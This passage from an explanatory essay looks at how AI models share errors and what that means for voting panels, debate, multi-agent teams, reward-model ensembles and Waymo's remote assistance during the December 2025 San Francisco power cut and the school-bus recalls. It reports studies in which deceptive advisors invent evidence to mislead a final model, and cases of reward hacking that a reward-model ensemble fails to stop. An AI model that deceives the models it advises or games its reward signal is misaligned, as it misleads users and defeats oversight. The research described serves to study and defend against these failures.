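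Each Helm question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, so random wrong answers would match about 13% of the time, but the models' matched 42% of the time on average.

Some of the closest pairs had an obvious connection, such as two Llama models that matched on 97% of their shared failures. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two. A user who consulted both for a second opinion would in effect have asked one model twice. (Models with a common base can also share hidden traits, as the experiments on subliminal learning suggest.)

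Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. On Helm, a regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure is only 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company. If two models from different companies are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, it rises to about 74%.

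This measure treats all wrong options alike, although some are more tempting than others. A competent model may be more likely to pick an option that is nearly right, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key would also make good models appear to share errors. Either explanation could account for some extreme cases in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which compares 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. All 37 failed the same 160 questions. On one of these, they all chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did.

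Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all questions and corrects for accuracy. They call it CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed rate of agreement, and c_exp is the rate we would expect from unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so c_exp is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is about 0.57. κ is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree.

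The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Counting only final answers would show complete disagreement, although their probabilities hardly differ.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both sets of questions, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and models built on Mamba, a different network design, were not clearly more diverse. Both studies are from 2025, so they don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 are even more alike.

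### What shared mistakes cost

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but random guessing could produce a similar figure. If every question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct guess 98.7% of the time. A majority vote gives weak models as much influence as strong ones. Weighting the models by their past accuracy might have helped, but both this and identifying the best single model require questions with known answers.

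Models that make similar errors can also affect people who deal with many separate organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which language models ranked the applicants and each firm interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of the applicants who got none may have been unsuitable, rather than rejected because of a shared mistake.

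In the same simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models from several companies, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did. Replacing an accurate advisor with a less accurate one just to make a panel more diverse can therefore make the panel worse.

### Five copies of one model

The simplest panel is a single model that answers the same question several times. Its answers vary because it picks each word partly at random. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested panels of five copies on seven benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The middle column gives the chance that at least three of five copies would be right if they erred independently and every question were equally hard.

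| Questions | One copy | Five copies, if independent | Five copies, measured vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 93.1% | 79.4% |

In arithmetic, the copies make different mistakes, so their wrong answers rarely match. Voting even scores higher than the figure in the middle column, because the right answer can win with only two votes if the three wrong answers differ. In medicine, voting adds less than one percentage point. If the model hasn't learned which drug treats a condition, asking it five times won't help, and all five copies may give the same wrong answer.

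Developers can therefore use repeated answers to remove random slips, but not mistakes stored in the weights that all the copies share.

### Voting or discussion

Developers often let the members of a panel discuss a question before they vote. In the usual version, each model gives an answer, reads the others' answers and answers again. After a set number of rounds, the panel returns the most common answer. In a centralised version, one model reads all the answers and writes the response for the next round.

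Choi and colleagues tested all these arrangements on the same questions. The table shows average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, using five copies of one model.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, no panel | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Central model, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
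| Central model, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Voting without discussion did best, and the panels with a central model did worse than a single copy. But for Qwen, the entire difference between voting and two rounds of discussion comes from the arithmetic test, where voting scored 99%, discussion 76% and the central model 43%. On the other six tests, voting and two rounds of discussion averaged about 73% each. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 percentage points when the arithmetic test was excluded.

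Discussion lowered accuracy less with a larger model. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on school mathematics with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of discussion, while one copy scored 75.7% and the central model scored 80.0%. When the researchers gave copies of the small model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of discussion did slightly better than voting on the medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%). But discussion rarely improved on a vote in these tests.

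Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of discussion that works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn has three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same kind. The share of right balls rises from 3/5 to 4/6 with probability 3/5 and falls to 3/6 with probability 2/5. Its average is still 3/5. Repeating the draws can make one kind of ball dominate, but on average it doesn't improve the share of right ones. (Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.)

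If five copies of a model each have an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. But if discussion leads all five to the same answer without improving their average accuracy, they all make the same errors, and the vote is right only 60% of the time.

The urn model assumes that the copies only count each other's answers. A language model that could recognise a good argument would do better, so the theorem doesn't rule out that discussion helps some models. But in the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, which suggests that they gained little from one another's arguments.

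Choi and colleagues also tested a rule that no copy could abandon a right answer. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. The rule can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key, and it also lets a copy keep a lucky guess, so the result is an upper limit. A practical version, in which a copy kept its answer whenever it matched the majority, scored about 75% after five rounds, still below a plain vote.

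### One bad member

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested panels that included a deceptive model. In these panels, called mixtures of agents, three models wrote advice, three more read it and wrote new advice, and a final model read the second set and answered.

In one task, the panel answered hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The final model couldn't see the passage, so it depended on the advice. The honest advisors had the passage and the correct answer, and were told to argue for that answer without stating it directly. A bad advisor was instead given a wrong answer to promote. In the harsher version, it also argued against the correct answer and could invent evidence.

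The table shows the accuracy of the final answer in the harsher version, for final models of three sizes. Every advisor had the full passage.

| Advice | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| Six honest advisors | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| One bad advisor out of six | 71.8% | 87.8% | 91.8% |
| Three bad advisors out of six | 23.0% | 39.2% | 43.0% |
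| Six bad advisors | 4.4% | 8.2% | 8.4% |

Larger final models were harder to mislead, but the improvement from 70 to 405 billion parameters was small. With three bad advisors, every final model did worse than with no advice.

Wolf and colleagues also tested a harder set-up, in which each advisor had only part of the passage. A single bad advisor then reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Removing the bad advisor raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points across the panels tested this way, even though each panel also lost that advisor's part of the passage. The false arguments therefore did more harm than the missing information.

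A majority vote would have done much better here. The final model read arguments from three advisors, one of them bad, and the researchers had given the other two the correct answer. If each advisor had only named an option, the majority would have been right every time. The final model went wrong because it had to decide which arguments to believe. But the set-up favours a vote, because honest advisors in real use aren't given the correct answer.

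Some results show that an error can spread through honest members. Wolf and colleagues placed three bad advisors in either the first group or the second, using the 70-billion-parameter final model and the full passage. Accuracy was 64.2% when the final model read the bad advisors directly, but 23.2% when the bad advisors came first and three honest advisors rewrote their advice, even though the honest advisors had the correct answer. Bad advisors who had read honest advice were less effective at misleading the final model.

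The other task used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests, in which another model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The panel scored 49.2%, compared with 38.1% for its final model working alone. One strong bad advisor reduced the panel's score to 37.9%, which cancelled the benefit of consulting six advisors.

### Removing the advice that doesn't fit

Wolf and colleagues also tested ways to protect the final model. In the most effective one, a program turns each piece of advice into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorts the advice into two groups and discards the smaller group. In the hardest version of the passage task, this raised accuracy from 44% to 82%, compared with 92% when all the advisors were honest. On AlpacaEval, it recovered the whole loss. Telling the final model which group each piece of advice belonged to, without removing any, raised accuracy on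 the passage task to only 55%.

Another method, which runs the final model on different subsets of the advice and then takes a vote, reached 61%. Three pieces of advice form seven non-empty subsets, and a bad piece is in four of them, which may explain why this vote helped so little.

Discarding minority advice works when bad advice is rare and different from the rest. If two of three advisors share an error, the filter discards the only good advice. Consensus sampling has a similar weakness, but unlike the filter, it has a formal limit on risk when enough of the models are safe.

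A final model that chooses between advisors may also favour some of them when none is deceptive. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%. A final model does much the same job as these judges, so it may have the same bias, although this experiment didn't test panels.

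### How the team passes on its work

In many teams of language models, the members do different jobs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one member of a team faulty, either by changing its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. They used six existing systems of three types:

- In a linear team, each member passes its work to the next.
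- In a flat team, all the members talk to each other.
- In a hierarchical team, the members also discuss the work, but one of them directs the others or judges their results.

Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in linear teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 5.5% in hierarchical ones across programming, mathematics, translation and judging the quality of text. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, so the size of their advantage is unclear. The comparison also included only two systems of each type, and these differed in their instructions and number of members.

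Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams did better because the judging member receives several attempts at the same job. In a linear team with one programmer and one tester, only the programmer writes the program. This may explain why a hierarchy helped here, while the central model in Choi and colleagues' experiment did badly. But the experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show which kind of central model is best.

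A faulty member reduced performance most in programming, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. When a program contained a single misleading comment that the bug had been corrected, all six systems accepted the faulty code. But inserted errors sometimes improved the result. In one case, a second model flagged an obvious inserted error, and the first model then fixed both that error and an older one that had not been flagged.

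In one programming team with a linear structure, a faulty member cut the share of problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. The share rose to 75.0% when an extra model checked every message and the members were told to challenge each other's work. Most such teams use the same model for every role, so the checker could easily miss errors that come from the model itself.

### Panels and unfamiliar inputs

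Most of these panels answered questions from standard benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, which may be hard but aren't necessarily unlike the models' training data. Even Colombian law, though specialised, may be familiar to the models. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how panels fail on difficult questions than of what happens in a new situation.

Experiments with reward models give more direct evidence. A reward model learns from people's comparisons between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. As developers train a language model to get high scores, the reward model scores answers increasingly unlike those that people compared.

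Using artificially generated preferences, Coste and colleagues (2023) argued that an ensemble of reward models effectively reduces the resulting reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each of three sizes, they trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds. They then made five reward models from each copy for each task, for a total of 25 per task and size.

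All 25 reward models did about equally well on comparisons like those in training. For one size and task, their average accuracy was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different copies of T5 picked different winners more than half the time. As the answers changed during reinforcement learning, they disagreed even more. Like the 100 copies of BERT, the reward models had learned different rules that gave the same results on familiar data.

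This disagreement made ensembles useful. In one test, a larger reward model compared the answers that the smaller ones chose with ordinary answers from the same language model:

| What chose the answer | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| An average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one copy of T5 | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from different copies of T5 | 90.0% |

Of the several combination rules the researchers compared, a plain average of the five scores was usually best or close to it. Taking the lowest score did worse overall, although the more cautious rules had a slight advantage for smaller models on one task. Caution made little difference in these experiments, whereas it clearly helped the driving ensemble of Filos and colleagues.

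Even the most varied ensembles failed when all five members shared a preference. For example, people in the training data liked slightly longer summaries. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, summaries were about twice as long and copied more from the original text. When the task was to write helpful replies, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the training data to about 50%. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries got shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

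These faults survived because every reward model extended the same trend to outputs unlike its training data. If all five have learned that longer is better, even their lowest score for a very long summary will be high. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the models in an ensemble often disagree about borderline cases near their training data but can all be confidently wrong far from it.

One evaluator made the ensembles look better than they were. The researchers found less reward hacking when they used a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensembles than when they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences. An evaluator that shares an ensemble's training data may therefore miss faults that the ensemble also misses.

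Later work has looked for ensembles that take less compute and are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews earlier research on ensembles that share most of their weights, and on a method that averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. According to the review, ensembles with separate small add-ons (LoRA) reduced reward hacking more than ensembles in which only the last layer differed. Averaging weights made the scores more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

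Using several evaluators doesn't reliably prevent a model's reward from rising while its accuracy falls. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model practised school mathematics and received its reward from several evaluating models instead of from known answers. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

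## Observations of systems in use

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software is uncertain, it can send a question to a person at a remote office, much as Cohen and colleagues' imitator queries its demonstrator. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars needed answers at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees the state's robotaxi services. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should cross, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the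 company introduced these checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

The times below come from Waymo's filing and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
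| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the return of cars to its depots |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the state's rules, or nearly two per car. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo also reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These figures don't give a failure rate, because some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, and a car that waited several minutes and then crossed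 may count in both totals.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold.

### Many requests at once

Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and served about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo's filing doesn't include how many assistants were on duty that evening or how many requests there were, so the figures in the following example are invented.

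Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and each answer takes one minute. On a normal evening, each car asks a question about once every 100 minutes, so the assistants receive about eight questions a minute and easily keep up. In a power cut, the cars ask 25 questions a minute, five more than the assistants can answer, so the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait nearly 14 minutes.

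The average number of questions is a poor guide to how many assistants a fleet needs. If the cars ask at unrelated times, more than 20 questions will arrive in only about one of every 10,000 minutes. If all 800 cars ask in the same minute and then ask nothing for the next 99, the average is the same, but the last car waits 40 minutes. Christiano had worried about this kind of simultaneous deferral.

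A car that stops to wait can also make other cars wait. Waymo accepts that its stationary cars added to the congestion, and congestion was one of the other reasons cars stopped. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking each other. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's question separately.

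Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and he blamed an "operational management failure". Software and management are hard to separate, though, because the number of remote assistants a company needs depends on how readily its cars ask for help. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants rules requiring backup remote staff for major failures.

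### What Waymo changed

Waymo had made two changes by the end of January 2026, according to its filing. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, the company said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative couldn't say how many people it had added. From July 2026, a California law required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

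Marking a region is a sensible remedy, because it deals with the shared cause of the questions instead of adding people to answer them. But cars will now cross some junctions without the check they would once have requested, so they rely more on their software. The remedy also applies only to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reports. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

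### How much of Waymo's driving is imitation?

Waymo's public accounts of the power cut describe what the cars are designed to do, but not how the company trained them. Its researchers have, however, published experiments with imitation. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network on recordings of human driving and found that plain behaviour cloning wasn't good enough, even with 30 million examples. They added artificial disturbances to the recordings, as Pomerleau had done with his shifted images, and trained the network with extra penalties for events such as collisions. A later Waymo paper, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu and colleagues, 2022), combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

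Both papers predate the software Waymo's cars were running in December 2025, and neither shows how much of it was learned by imitation. Waymo's engineers could have written the four-way-stop behaviour as a rule, or a network could have learned it from human drivers. The power cut is therefore evidence about what happens when a fleet's cars request help, not evidence that imitation failed.

### The same error in every car

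Waymo's cars have also repeatedly made the same error around school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that, in certain circumstances, a Waymo car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus would set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

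NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a report that a Waymo taxi had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The regulator thought there had very likely been other incidents, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, an error that occurs once in a million miles would happen about twice a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon documented 19 incidents. Five of them happened after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

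In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which had already received the new software. The incidents continued, and the Austin total was 24 by January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). In November 2026, the regulator opened a further inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

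The recalled cars all used the same generation of Waymo's driving system. If another of these cars had come to the same bus, it could easily have made the same mistake, so a large fleet doesn't provide many independent decisions. Shared software lets a company correct every car at once, but an inadequate correction also reaches every car.

Two more recalls in 2026 concerned faults in shared software. On faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA also describes how cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a solution.

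Asking a person didn't always prevent the school-bus error either. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and the board hasn't yet determined the cause.

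Here the car had stopped correctly and sent the right question, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. An assistant who can give this answer doesn't meet Kosoy's standard of an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake.

### Limits of field evidence

Companies choose much of what the public learns about their systems. At a conference with the state commission on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). But Waymo claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released the total three weeks later without the location or length of each stop. The county transportation authority notes that the company also declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic (SFCTA, 2026).

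The city's figures are incomplete too, because its staff had more urgent work than recording stalled taxis. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while SFMTA counts at least four such incidents. Waymo also says in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours, but the head of the city's emergency department told the March hearing that problems had begun almost immediately. Both could be right if the early problems happened away from dark signals. KQED and the county authority mistakenly describe the roughly 1,500 stops as if each had involved a different car, which would mean nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area.

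Some mistakes are also much easier to notice than others. The bus in the January incident had cameras to record vehicles that fail to stop. An equally common mistake at an ordinary junction might leave no public record. In November 2026, Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations over school buses since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The absence of citations is encouraging but doesn't prove that there were no violations, and schools were closed for part of that time.

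There is no good comparison group either. Calls to the city's emergency number rose by about 40% on the day of the power cut, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The city says it can't easily separate the effects of stalled taxis from those of the power cut. A proper comparison would need a similar fleet that drove the same streets without asking for confirmation. Waymo claims its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco, but this figure compares the whole driving system with people, so it can't isolate the benefit of asking for help.

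The same problem affects the school-bus cases. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident, four of them before the Waymo car did. To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group meets, as well as how many it passes illegally.

There are also very few public cases in which disagreement between advisors is known to have prevented harm. If a remote assistant stops a car from making a dangerous crossing, the only visible result is that the car waited. Waymo's total of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how many involved a request to an assistant, or how often an assistant told a car not to go. The company also hasn't said that disagreement between models triggers these requests, and a single model could trigger them whenever its confidence is low.

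Companies could measure the benefit of having self-driving cars ask assistants before crossing by recording what each car would have done without an answer. Suppose cars made 5,000 requests and would have crossed immediately in 4,000 of those cases, and assistants answered "wait" in 50 of the 4,000. Investigators could then examine the 50 recordings to see whether a collision was likely. If assistants had instead approved all 4,000 crossings, the requests would have delayed those cars without preventing any harm.
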